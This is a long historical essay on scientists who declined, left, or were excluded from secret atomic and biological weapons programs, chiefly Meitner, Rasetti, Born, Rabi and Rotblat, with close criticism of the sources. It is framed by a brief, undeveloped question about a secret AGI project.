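# Scientists who refused or quit secret weapons programs, where they went, and what this suggests for a secret AGI project

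## The secret programs, and what counts as refusing one

During the twentieth century, several governments sought scientists to build atomic, hydrogen and biological weapons in secret. Some of those they approached declined, others joined and quit partway through, and a few fled abroad with what they knew. Their cases bear on the old question of whether one person's refusal makes any difference to a weapon that a state is determined to have. They also bear on what might happen if a government secretly recruited researchers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

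In a secret program, a government works on weapons and hides the work's purpose, results and often its existence from the public. Most of the known cases of scientists refusing or quitting such work come from five programs.

### The programs

The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the first atomic bombs, became an Army program in 1942. The historian Alex Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* dates President Franklin Roosevelt's authorization to March of that year. The Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District as the employer, though contractors such as the chemical company Du Pont paid much of the workforce. The Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project* lists the district's main sites as Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Hanford in Washington State and Los Alamos in New Mexico. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013)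 puts the cost at $2 billion, a little under 1% of US spending on the war. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but turnover was so high that Wellerstein estimates about half a million people worked on the bomb before August 1945. Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the weapon, accounted for a couple of thousand at most.

The American hydrogen bomb program grew out of this one. In January 1950 President Harry Truman announced that he had directed the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the Army's plants and laboratories, to continue work on the new weapon. The first full-scale test followed in November 1952, and a 1954 test called Castle Bravo had the force of 15 million tons of TNT (Gronlund, 2023, *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*). The commission did the design work at Los Alamos and, from 1952, at a second laboratory in Livermore,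 California. The University of California managed both, so a weapons physicist was often formally a university employee. The program shared staff and plants with the rest of the nuclear arsenal, so its size is hard to state separately. It was unusual for a secret program because Truman had announced it. The designs were secret, but a physicist whom the laboratories approached in 1950 knew what the work was for.

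The Soviet atomic project started small during the war under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. It became a crash program after Hiroshima, when Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, in charge. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949. The state was the only employer, and some of the laborers were prisoners. Wellerstein cites estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the project in all, a share of the population close to that of the American project. He suspects fewer of them were free to quit over wages or conditions than in the American project.

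The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons for decades when it signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which bans them, in 1972. The next year, the government founded Biopreparat, an organization that passed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* gives two roughly compatible estimates of the program's size. One is that between 25,000 and 32,000 people worked in a network of military and civilian institutes, with another 10,000 or so in Defense Ministry laboratories. The other is a total of more than 40,000 people, of whom 9,000 were scientists.

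The Western biological programs were smaller and ended earlier. In 1940, Britain began work at Porton Down, a military research station in southern England. The US Army followed in 1943 at Camp Detrick in Maryland, with a wartime staff of a few thousand. In both countries, the defense establishment employed a mix of soldiers and civilian scientists. Britain gave up offensive work in the 1950s, and President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive program in November 1969.

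### Four kinds of departure

A refuser is someone who declined an invitation to join a program. A leaver joined and then quit while the program was still running. A defector left for another state and told it what they knew. Two senior Biopreparat scientists did this, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Kanatjan Alibekov, better known as Ken Alibek, in 1992. An excluded scientist is someone the authorities kept out or removed, regardless of what the scientist wanted.

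These definitions leave motive out, because motive is usually the hardest thing to establish. They also leave some awkward cases, and the most famous of these is Albert Einstein. He signed the letter of August 1939 that warned Roosevelt about a German atomic bomb, he never worked on the American one, and after the war he regretted the letter. It would be easy to take him for a refuser. But the authorities had ruled him out before he could refuse anything. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project*, Army Intelligence denied him clearance in July 1940, and the rules later barred the project's scientists from consulting him. (The museum describes this as clearance for the Manhattan Project, which by its own dates did not begin until December 1941. In July 1940 there was only a modest government program of uranium research to keep him out of.)

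The Army had asked the FBI about Einstein. *Albert Einstein and the Atomic Bomb*, by his biographer Jürgen Neffe, quotes the bureau's conclusion that it "would not recommend the employment of Dr. Einstein on matters of a secret nature". The World Socialist Web Site (2002) prints a longer version that adds "without a very careful investigation", so the bureau did not rule him out entirely. The evidence was poor. About 80 percent of the dossier came from a sixteen-page pamphlet that the Woman Patriot Corporation had used in 1932 to try to keep Einstein out of the country.

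Neffe thinks Einstein probably never learned of the decision. Einstein was willing to do other war work. In August 1943 he sent the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance a signed contract (Einstein, *Letter of Albert Einstein to the Lieutenant Stephen Brunauer*, 1943), and he went on to advise on torpedoes for $25 a day. We don't know whether he would have agreed to work on the bomb. He belongs with the excluded scientists, so his case is not evidence of how a program fares when an eminent physicist turns it down.

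People who leave for ordinary reasons are harder to classify. Edward Condon, a physicist from the Westinghouse Research Laboratories, left Los Alamos after a month. He told his superiors that the security policy depressed him and that he would be more use to the war effort at Westinghouse. Neither reason was an objection to the bomb, but he still counts as a leaver, as would a chemist who went home to look after a sick parent, because an outsider often cannot tell the reasons apart. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944 once he knew that Germany had no bomb, but he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife. Motive is better treated as a separate question, with its own evidence.

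Someone who objects but stays fits none of the four categories. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 68 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory petitioned Truman against using the bomb on Japan. The physicist Robert Wilson, according to *The Physicist Who Quit Los Alamos, on Principle*, had qualms but kept working to the end. The petition failed. Such dissent can change how a government uses a weapon, but the program still has the dissenters' labor.

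By May 1986, Gronlund reports, 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had pledged not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defense program that President Ronald Reagan had announced three years before. A boycott like this also falls outside the definitions, because the signers turned down grants in advance and in public, from a program whose purpose everyone knew, and people who refuse secret work usually have none of those advantages.

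### Clearance and compartmentalization

Two security practices account for much of that difference. Security clearance is official permission to see secret information, which the authorities grant after a background check and can later withdraw. Compartmentalization means giving each worker only the information their own task needs. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, both applied to the uranium work from June 1940, when it came under the committee that ran American defense research. The Army later took compartmentalization much further, breaking up plant blueprints so that no one reader could make out the whole and telling plant managers to split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". The Federation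 of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) credits the Manhattan Project with setting the template for the secret programs of the Cold War and after.

Security clearance affects who can refuse, because only people who are invited to join can say no. The FBI held Einstein's support for an antiwar congress against him. If security officers treat political dissent as a risk, they will tend to turn away some of the people most likely to object. Officials are less strict when they badly want someone. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer concluded that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, "may still be connected with the Communist Party". Groves still ordered his clearance the next month, because he considered him "absolutely essential to the project".

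People who were invited to join might have to decide before they knew what the work was. The Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight* on why people joined includes Bill Wilcox, who asked at his job interview what he would be working on at Oak Ridge and was told only that it was secret. The chemist Glenn Seaborg told prospective recruits that the work mattered more than the discovery of electricity, then added, "You just come here and I'll tell you what it is." He remembered that this almost always brought them. A recruit who had not been told about the weapon could turn down the job because of the secrecy, the pay or the move to Tennessee, but hardly because he objected to the weapon.

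Many people never learned what they were working on in time to refuse. Officials gave workers at Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant a plausible but false account of the process and the product. James Forde, who washed test tubes in a laboratory at Columbia University, found out from the newspaper headline about the bomb. Rotblat (1985) describes the most troubling case. He recalled that when he began bomb research at Liverpool University, his professor, James Chadwick, gave him two young assistants. One was a Quaker who had refused to do war work, so the authorities had sent him to the university for academic duties. He was then diverted to the atomic bomb, and Rotblat was not allowed to tell him what the research was for.

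Los Alamos was the main exception. Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia there, and the senior scientists talked openly, though only "inside the fence", in the Nuclear Museum's words. So the people in a position to object to the bomb, rather than to the working conditions, were a small and highly trained minority. Even they could not easily explain their objections, because every worker on the project had to sign a pledge of silence, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy*. A scientist who leaves without giving his real reason has little chance of persuading anyone to follow.

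### A lopsided record

The Army did keep figures on why people resigned. Wellerstein reproduces those for construction workers at Hanford, where turnover averaged 20% a month: 26% cited illness, 19% were moving elsewhere, 14% had found another job, 13% disliked the working conditions, and the rest cited family illness, poor housing, military service or wages. The percentages add up to 100, and none of the categories is for objections to the work. This is weak evidence about whether people quit for reasons of conscience, since hardly any of these workers knew what Hanford was for.

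Refusals by scientists left even fewer records. An approach might be a conversation between colleagues, an employer has little reason to keep papers on someone it never employed, and the person who refused might be under orders not to mention the offer. Surviving accounts tend to come from people eminent enough for others to want their memoirs, and even eminence was not always enough. Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, yet *The Physicist Who Quit Los Alamos, on Principle* describes an editor of an antinuclear magazine who had never heard of him until he published his account in 1985, forty years after he left. An unknown technician who left for the same reason would probably have left no record at all. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how common refusal was, and they surely overstate the share of refusers who were famous.

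Memoirs give the fullest account of motive, but scientists write them long afterward, and readers simplify them further. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat describes his shock when Groves remarked in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, but says he asked to leave once it was evident that Germany had given up its bomb project. Scientific American's *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists’ Moral and Ethical Responsibilities* attributes his departure to the remark. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein reported in The New York Review of Books in 2005 that the remark was not what finally made Rotblat leave. Bernstein's version deserves more weight because he had asked Rotblat directly, by e-mail.

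Oral histories include people who would never have written a book, such as Forde. They also favor those who lived long enough to be interviewed, and speakers tend to tell stories they know listeners enjoy. On his blog Restricted Data, Wellerstein lists the stock stories about secrecy, which present it as absurd (as in the physicist Richard Feynman's tales of cracking safes at Los Alamos), tragic, or counterproductive. Participants also had positions to defend. Szilard told Congress that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, while Groves maintained that it made his people more efficient.

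Declassified files are less reliable than they look, because although they date from the time, officials wrote down what they believed and were often wrong. Einstein's FBI file contains a claim that Soviet spies had used his private cable address in Berlin, but Physics Today's *The Einstein File* points out that he had no such address. The Manhattan Project's internal history, written in 1944, credited its security officers with stopping any substantial leak to foreign spies, an error that Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, found on a page the government had only just released. Files are also incomplete. According to Neffe, the one document missing from Einstein's is the letter explaining why he was excluded. A single document can also mislead when read alone. In February 1943 Aydelotte (1943), in *Frank Aydelotte to Albert Einstein, 3 Feb 1943*, returned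 a contract form to Einstein and advised him not to sign it. That might look like evidence of refusal, but Aydelotte went on to promise to look for other war work for him.

Most readers learn about these people from obituaries and short biographies, which often describe someone as the "only" scientist to leave. A catalogue note at Digital Commonwealth, an online archive, calls Rotblat the only scientist to quit the Manhattan Project, but Condon also quit, after a month at Los Alamos. Gronlund's narrower claim, that Rotblat was the only one to leave on moral grounds, may well be right, though she places his departure after Germany's defeat, and he sailed for Britain more than four months before it. The Nuclear Museum says he left "ostensibly" on grounds of conscience. Sometimes an obituary preserves a source that is otherwise hard to find. The Independent's *Sir Joseph Rotblat* quotes an unpublished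 article by Rotblat about the conversations that led security officers to suspect him of spying.

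## Declining to join the atomic bomb project

The best-known physicists who turned down work on the atomic bomb are Lise Meitner, Franco Rasetti, Max Born and Isidor Rabi. Meitner and Rabi declined to go to Los Alamos. Born refused to join Tube Alloys, the British bomb project, and Rasetti refused a post at its laboratory in Montreal. Tube Alloys later merged with the Manhattan Project, according to University Affairs' *Rediscovering a secret science lab*, so all four turned down parts of what became one effort. Their reasons differed, and Rabi went on to help the project he had declined to join.

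### Lise Meitner

Lise Meitner was an Austrian physicist who worked in Berlin for about thirty years and helped discover nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus on which the bomb depends. She came from a Jewish family and fled to Sweden in 1938. In 1943 she was invited to join a group of British scientists at Los Alamos that included her nephew Otto Frisch. She answered, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes* traces the sentence to page 305 of Ruth Lewin Sime's 1996 biography. Museums and websites repeat it so often that it can look better attested than it is.

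The sentence does not give a reason. Sime, quoted in Watkins's *In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb* (2011), attributes the refusal to "a deep revulsion". Watkins links this to the First World War, when Meitner served as an X-ray technician and saw what the fighting did to soldiers. She later wrote to a friend of her "inner fright" when people view the deaths of others "more with a feeling of success than sorrow". Nothing in these accounts suggests that she doubted the bomb would work or that she had other war work to do.

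Meitner objected to making the bomb but still hoped it would do some good. On August 9, 1945, three days after Hiroshima, she told Eleanor Roosevelt in an NBC interview that she hoped its construction would help "to finish this awful war". Women in Peace's *Lise Meitner* quotes this remark and also describes her as a lifelong pacifist, a description that fits the remark rather poorly. A radio interview in the last days of a war may not reflect her private opinion, but the remark is a reason not to infer her general position on the war from her one sentence of 1943.

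Because she refused, Meitner stayed in Sweden, where Watkins says she faced prejudice against women in science. At Los Alamos she would have been among nuclear physicists again. She did not get a proper position until 1947, at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Many people still assumed she had worked on the bomb. When she visited the United States in 1946, the Women's National Press Club named her Woman of the Year. She remarked that she had become a celebrity for having "left Germany with the bomb in her purse". She died in Cambridge, England, in 1968. Frisch, who had gone to Los Alamos, wrote the inscription for her headstone, which calls her "a physicist who never lost her humanity".

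### Franco Rasetti

Rasetti left much more evidence, though some of it conflicts. In Rome he had been the leading experimentalist in Enrico Fermi's group, which discovered in 1934 that slowing neutrons makes them far better at setting off nuclear reactions. He disliked Fascism, and in 1939 he left for Laval University in Quebec City, which had appointed him professor of physics at $5,000 a year.

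The fullest account of the offer is an Italian biography by Braccini, Bobrowska-Braccini and Ouellet (2023), *Franco Rasetti. Lo scienziato che disse no alla bomba*. In September 1942, it says, Hans von Halban and George Placzek asked Rasetti to join a secret laboratory at the University of Montreal. Halban, an Austrian-born physicist, was its director, and Placzek had once worked alongside Rasetti in Rome. Canada paid for the premises, equipment and salaries, while Britain supplied the scientists, who hoped to achieve a nuclear chain reaction using heavy water. They offered Rasetti excellent conditions for research and an attractive salary. Halban could not tell him everything, because of military secrecy, but Rasetti understood at once what the work was for. (An obituary by Battimelli (2002), in *Franco Rasetti*, dates the offer to early 1943 instead.)

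Rasetti gave two accounts of the approach. In February 1982, he told the archivist Judith Goodstein that nobody had put any pressure on him: "I said no, I didn't want to, and that was that" (*Interview with Franco Rasetti*, Goodstein 2002). But in a November 1983 note to his friend René Bureau, he wrote that Halban and Placzek had pressed him to join and had brought him to Montreal for that purpose. The two accounts are compatible if he meant in 1982 that no government had pressured him, since he had just explained that the laboratory was independent of the Canadian authorities. He was also eighty, and his memory was fallible. He told Goodstein that Bruno Pontecorvo, another member of the Rome group, had been his assistant at Laval, but the biography, which is based on the university's records, identifies the assistant as Bruno's brother Paolo.

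The best-known version of the refusal is more dramatic: "My answer is NO and it is final!" The biography opens its account of the offer with these words but gives no source for them, although it footnotes Rasetti's other remarks about Montreal. *A nuclear explosion in the soul*, an article in the University of Bern's magazine *uniaktuell*, repeats the quote. Saverio Braccini, who wrote the article, also co-wrote the biography, so the article is not independent confirmation.

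Rasetti did not give Goodstein a reason, but a letter he wrote just after the war, quoted by uniaktuell, is better evidence of his motive. He was "so disgusted with the latest applications of physics" that he was seriously thinking of working only on geology and biology, and he thanked God that he had managed to have nothing to do with those applications. He wrote this once the bomb existed, and may have felt less strongly in 1942. Battimelli credits him with two motives, an ethical objection to using science for destruction and a dislike of "large, controlled enterprises". The second fits his work at Laval, where he built more than sixty radiation counters by himself, but it would also have been a reason to turn down a large laboratory with a peaceful purpose. His student Larkin Kerwin, quoted by Watkins, said that Rasetti was "not a pacifist in the usual sense" but considered war stupid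 and did not want to be involved in stupid things.

Rasetti seemed to be in a weak position when he refused. Italy's entry into the war in 1940 had made him an enemy alien, so he had to register with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and could not leave Quebec without permission. That October, some students at Laval were asking what he was doing there and how much he earned. But the university protected him. Its rector had already assured the police that Rasetti had no sympathy for Mussolini and that Laval had approached him first. As far as the biography shows, he suffered no penalty for refusing. He told Goodstein that Laval had been an excellent place to spend the war because "one wasn't under any pressure from either side".

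Rasetti became interested in fossils before the Montreal offer, so the bomb did not start his move out of physics, though it may have hastened it. Insects had been his passion since childhood, but he found too few species of them in Quebec to be interesting, so he crossed the St Lawrence with a hammer and chisel to look for trilobites, extinct sea creatures from about 500 million years ago. By July 1941, when he happened to meet the Smithsonian's trilobite specialist in British Columbia, he had a couple of thousand specimens. According to Battimelli, he also resumed his research on neutrons at Laval, switched to cosmic rays in 1941, and became the first person to measure the lifetime of the muon, if only roughly. Popular accounts tend to say instead that he turned down the bomb and then gave up nuclear physics for nature, and uniaktuell says he stopped all his neutron research as soon as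 he reached Laval.

Refusing does not seem to have damaged his career. Braccini and colleagues write that he knew refusing would leave him on the margins of international science, and he told Goodstein that Laval felt too isolated after the war. But three American universities then offered him jobs at the same time, and in 1947 he chose Johns Hopkins. It may have helped that hardly anyone knew he had refused. According to the biography, no scientist in Quebec knew that the Montreal laboratory had approached him. At Johns Hopkins he did little research in physics, won the highest prize for work on Cambrian fossils in 1952, and later became an authority on alpine flowers.

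In 1953 the US government paid $300,000 to the holders of the Rome group's patent on slow neutrons, which covered work Rasetti had done before he declined to join the bomb project. He accepted his share. uniaktuell reports that in 1973, aged 72, he was in a psychiatric hospital in Florence, obsessed with the bomb and calling out about it in the corridors. He died in 2001, aged 100.

### Max Born

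Born is the clearest case of a scientist who refused on almost entirely moral grounds. He helped found quantum mechanics and had taught Oppenheimer. He fled Germany in 1933 and was a professor at Edinburgh when the British project tried to recruit him. Watkins quotes him explaining that he was opposed to "war work of this character that seemed so horrible". Born was not a pacifist. He considered the Nazi regime the greatest evil in human history, wanted it destroyed, and accepted that only "crude power" could do it. But he objected to winning by killing ordinary people and destroying their homes. He opposed the bombing of cities in general, so his objection did not depend on whether the atomic bomb would work or whether Germany was building one.

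Born was looking back after Hiroshima, which weakens this evidence, but his conduct during the war provides some support. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, worked with him at Edinburgh. When the British team invited Fuchs to join, Born advised him to refuse as well. Fuchs accepted, moved with the team to the Manhattan Project, and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Born knew that Fuchs was a Communist but not that he was a spy, and he attributed the decision to hatred of Hitler. Einstein's biographer Ronald Clark remarked that postwar history might have been different if Born had persuaded Fuchs. Born failed even though he knew Fuchs well and, unlike Rotblat at Los Alamos, was free to argue his case.

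Born stayed in physics after the war and won a Nobel Prize in 1954. He also tried to promote a code of ethics for scientists, modelled on the one for physicians, but the secretary of the Royal Society told him that the society dealt with "improving natural knowledge" and not with morals. In 1955 he signed the manifesto against nuclear weapons that Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had organized. He held up a former student, Helen Smith, as an example to other scientists because she gave up physics for the law after hearing about Hiroshima. No weapons program had asked her to join, however, so she belongs to a different category from Born.

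### Isidor Rabi

Oppenheimer wanted Rabi, a physicist from Columbia University, as his second-in-command at Los Alamos. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* calls the post associate director, and the Nuclear Museum calls it deputy director. Rabi was already working on radar at the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He led its group on the magnetron, a tube that generates microwaves, and the National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993) describes him as a major source of new research ideas there.

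Rabi gave several reasons for turning Oppenheimer down. The mathematician Lamperti, drawing on Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's biography of Oppenheimer, thinks the main one was probably radar (*Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, 2012). "I'm very serious about this war," Rabi recalled saying. "We could lose it with insufficient radar." Many of his colleagues considered the bomb a long shot. One of them, Robert Bacher, who later joined the project himself, reported a widespread feeling at MIT that it was crazy to move people from radar to "this fool's project out there". Rabi's wife did not want to move to New Mexico, and the couple thought it would be bad for their children. Rabi had also disliked bombing since he saw photographs of the Japanese attack on Shanghai, because a bomb "falls on the just and the unjust". In Powers's version (*Rabi*, 1988), he told Oppenheimer that he wanted no part in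 making a bomb the culmination of three centuries of physics.

Rabi's doubt about the bomb should have faded as it came to look feasible, and his preference for radar once the Allies had enough of it, but a moral objection would have outlasted both. His actions suggest that his moral objection was sincere but limited. He acknowledged that his radar work had helped bombers find German cities, and said he "didn't mind so much bombing Germans because they were Nazis". He accepted the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as helping to end the war quickly. His conduct best fits the belief that radar mattered more, although people like to quote his line about three centuries of physics.

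Rabi also helped make the bomb. *I.I. Rabi (1898–1988)*, an online biography, says that he reluctantly agreed to be a visiting consultant, free to come and go under a rare exception to the security rules. His Los Angeles Times obituary, *Isidor I. Rabi Dies; He Helped Develop A-Bomb and Radar*, describes him as Oppenheimer's "trouble shooter" and a go-between with the military, though its headline doesn't mention that he had refused to join. He was at the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, and Powers says that he correctly guessed its force beforehand. An essay from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation says that Rabi "refused to join the Manhattan Project" but does not mention the consulting, so its readers would think he stayed out of the project entirely, as Meitner did.

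Rabi counts as a refuser, though it makes more sense to call his a partial refusal, in which the person turns down the job but still helps the program. A refusal can deprive a program of a scientist's labor, advice and good name, and Rabi withheld only most of his labor. His advice may have been worth a good deal, because Los Alamos had many capable physicists by then but fewer people whom both Oppenheimer and the Army would listen to. His case is good evidence that a physicist could decline full-time work on the bomb without being shut out, but it does not show how Los Alamos would have managed without him.

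This arrangement also kept him close to people in power. Rabi won the Nobel Prize in 1944, succeeded Oppenheimer as chair of the Atomic Energy Commission's main advisory committee, and advised President Eisenhower on science. When Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954, Rabi could defend him with first-hand knowledge of his achievements. Refusing outright in 1942 might have left Rabi less morally implicated in the bomb, but he would have had much less say in what the government did with it afterwards.

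### What made refusal possible

None of the four worked for the organization trying to recruit them, so they could refuse without having to resign, ask permission to leave or find another income. Rabi, Born and Rasetti had senior posts, but Meitner's position was poor. All four also knew enough nuclear physics to guess why a secret laboratory might want them, unlike a recruit such as Bill Wilcox at Oak Ridge.

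Scientists did not have to live far away to refuse. Meitner was in a neutral country, where neither Britain nor the United States could compel her, but Rasetti refused just as easily even though the police already controlled his movements. Part of the explanation may be that the recruiters were fellow physicists and often friends, who could accept a refusal more gracefully than an army could. Placzek and Oppenheimer were asking people they had known for years.

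Useful war work also gave refusers some protection, because it made it harder to accuse them of shirking. Rabi was working on radar. Leon Katz, a Canadian physicist whom Watkins includes among the refusers, turned down an offer to work on the bomb while he was improving the accuracy of the US Navy's large guns at Westinghouse in Pittsburgh. But Rasetti told Goodstein that he did no secret war work, and this does not seem to have harmed him.

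The effect of reputation is the hardest to judge, because eminent refusers are also the most likely to be remembered. Goodstein's interview with Rasetti is more than fifty pages long, mostly about physics in the 1920s and 1930s, and less than a page is about his refusal. If he had been a minor figure, nobody would have interviewed him. So although nearly all the known refusers were eminent, we cannot infer that a scientist had to be eminent to refuse.

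Katz's case is a small piece of evidence against that inference. He had only finished his doctorate in 1942, but went on to a long career at the University of Saskatchewan, where he published more than fifty papers. Few people outside Canada have heard of him. Watkins ends his article by asking readers to write in if they know of anyone else who refused.

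## Leaving the Manhattan Project from inside

Physicists could refuse to join the bomb project without anyone's permission, but those already at Los Alamos had to ask to be released, and security officers there wanted to know their reasons. Joseph Rotblat asked in late 1944. His account, *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), is the best-known description of quitting the Manhattan Project, but he wrote it forty years later, and some of his memories do not match other evidence.

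### Why Rotblat joined

Rotblat came from Warsaw to Liverpool in April 1939 to work under James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. He could not afford to bring his wife, Tola. According to the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*, he went back for her that August, found her too ill to travel, and left without her two days before Germany invaded Poland.

By then Rotblat had realized that an atomic bomb might be possible. In *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (1989), he told the historian Martin Sherwin how hard he had found the decision to work on one. On the August visit, he showed his rough calculations to his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, and asked what he should do. Wertenstein would not decide for him, but said that he would not do such work himself. Rotblat eventually justified the work as deterrence, since an Allied bomb might stop Hitler from using a German one. After Poland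 fell, he took the idea to Chadwick. He told Sherwin that fear of the Germans was his only reason, so his willingness to work on the bomb depended on the threat from Germany, which could change.

Rotblat almost missed Los Alamos. The agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill admitted only British subjects to the British team, so Britain gave the foreign-born members citizenship overnight, but Rotblat refused it. The Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* explains that he felt a duty to go home after the war and rebuild science teaching in Poland, where the Germans had murdered many of his colleagues. The others left without him, and about two weeks later Chadwick persuaded General Groves to make an exception.

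### From Groves's remark to the request to leave

Rotblat was lodging with the Chadwicks at Los Alamos in March 1944 when Groves came to dinner and made his remark about the Soviets. Groves visited Los Alamos from the 1st to the 3rd of that month and again from the 25th to the 29th. His biographer, Stan Norris, gives these dates in a comment on Wellerstein's blog post *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (2012), and thinks the dinner more likely took place during the later visit. Rotblat remembered reaching Los Alamos in January, but Norris found him listed in Groves's appointment book for February 25, in Washington.

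Rotblat did not claim to remember Groves's exact words, and his versions differ. In 1985 he wrote that Groves had called subduing the Soviets the "real purpose" of the bomb. In a 1986 interview, which the Department of Energy quotes, his version was "the whole purpose of this project". Three years later he told Sherwin that Groves had described it as one purpose. The difference matters because Groves may have been merely looking ahead if he saw the Soviet Union as one reason among several, but calling it the whole purpose would have meant telling Rotblat that the project had nothing to do with Hitler. Wellerstein finds the remark plausible but a little "too perfect".

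The remark shocked him, whatever its exact wording. Thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front, and their fighting was giving the Allies time to prepare the landings in France. He told Sherwin that he had been too stunned to answer, and that Chadwick, who never said much, let the conversation move on.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr gave Rotblat a second reason for unease. Bohr used to come to Rotblat's room in the morning to hear the BBC news on the radio, and sometimes he stayed to talk about the nuclear arms race he expected between East and West. Until then, Rotblat told Sherwin, he had thought only about beating the Germans to the bomb.

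He still worked at Los Alamos for another eight months, and the size of the American effort gradually persuaded him that Germany could not match it. If the United States, with its industry intact, was taking this long, a country losing a war on two fronts was unlikely to build a bomb first. But he could not be certain, and in a 1998 interview, which another reader quotes in a comment on Wellerstein's post, he said he had stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut.

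Chadwick removed that doubt. He had moved to Washington to head the British Mission, the team of British scientists on the project, and on a visit to Los Alamos he told Rotblat that intelligence reports showed the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat dated this conversation to October 1944. Sherwin was surprised, because the Alsos mission, the Allied team searching Europe for traces of a German bomb, had not yet found its proof. The Department of Energy puts the conversation in November. Rotblat insisted on October, and he had a fair argument for having heard early, since Chadwick had shared intelligence with him before. He had once asked Rotblat to calculate whether the Germans could poison London with radioactive shells fired from across the Channel. (Rotblat concluded that they could not make enough material.)

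The news decided him. He told Sherwin that Groves and Bohr had only strengthened doubts he already had.

### The dossier, the cover story and the lost box

Rotblat was a member of the British Mission, so he answered to Chadwick, not Oppenheimer. Chadwick disagreed with his reasons and expected trouble with the Americans, but he took Rotblat's request to leave to Captain Peer de Silva, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos. De Silva showed Chadwick a thick dossier on Rotblat. According to the agents who compiled it, Rotblat had arranged with a contact in Santa Fe to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland, and hand over the secrets of the bomb.

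Rotblat called this a "load of rubbish" with "a grain of truth" in it. He had been visiting a woman in Santa Fe, whom the Nuclear Museum names as Elspeth Bobbs. He said that he was helping someone in distress and that Chadwick had given him permission, but the visits still broke a security rule. The agents had recorded conversations with dates and places, which saved him because he could show that he had been somewhere else.

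De Silva admitted that the dossier was worthless, but he forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, Tola. It was a good cover story because it was partly true. He had no idea what had happened to her. His colleagues gave him a farewell party without knowing the real reason he was leaving. In March 1945, back in England, he learned from his brother-in-law that the Nazis had murdered Tola and her mother in the Belzec extermination camp.

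On the way home, Rotblat stayed with the Chadwicks in Washington. He had packed his research notes, letters and other records in a box, which Chadwick helped him load onto the train to New York. When he arrived a few hours later, the box was gone. He sailed on Christmas Eve and never got it back. The Nuclear Museum mentions a suspicion that de Silva took it to keep the papers from the Soviets, but offers no evidence. Some of Rotblat's Los Alamos papers survived. The catalogue of his archive, Cambridge University Library's *Nuclear physics and medical physics research, 1937*, lists a small group from his work there in 1944.

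*Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that documents in his archive are inconsistent with parts of his account. Rotblat himself had told readers in 1985 that he was leaving out personal matters, but that this did not make them unimportant. His biographer Andrew Brown thinks the omissions hide a different story. According to Wellerstein, who heard him speak in 2012, Brown argued that Rotblat was in effect pushed out. Groves had admitted several French scientists to the Canadian branch of the project. After the liberation of France, they wanted to visit their old chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist, in Paris. This caused a row between Washington and London. Chadwick could simplify matters by removing from the mission everyone who was not British, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen.

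The dates don't fit this theory well. Wellerstein notes that the French problem surfaced in December 1944, whereas Rotblat said he learned about Germany in October and asked to leave within days. If he was right, the French problem did not prompt his request, though it may have made Chadwick less inclined to talk him out of it. Rotblat could have misremembered the date by a month or two, as he seems to have done with his arrival. Even so, he could have wanted to leave just as the authorities became glad to see him go, and Brown does not appear to doubt that his convictions were sincere. Brown's argument does weaken the idea that the authorities wanted to keep Rotblat.

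### What leaving cost him

Rotblat's career did not suffer. Liverpool put him in charge of nuclear physics, and according to Cambridge University Library's *Sir James Chadwick, 1945*, he and Chadwick exchanged letters over the next few years about the laboratory's rebuilding, cyclotron, staffing and grants. They also wrote about Rotblat's application for British citizenship, which he finally made to help his surviving relatives leave Poland. He became a citizen in 1946.

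Rotblat also kept more ties to nuclear weapons work than short biographies suggest. His archive includes papers from postwar work on Tube Alloys, the British bomb project. Brown says Rotblat also spent several years teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would go on to the British atomic program. Rotblat says the bomb convinced him that even pure research soon finds applications, so he wanted to choose the applications himself. He chose medicine, but made the change only around 1949 or 1950, when he became professor of physics at St Bartholomew's Hospital Medical College in London. He stayed there until 1976, studying how radiation damages living tissue, often with his colleague P. J. Lindop.

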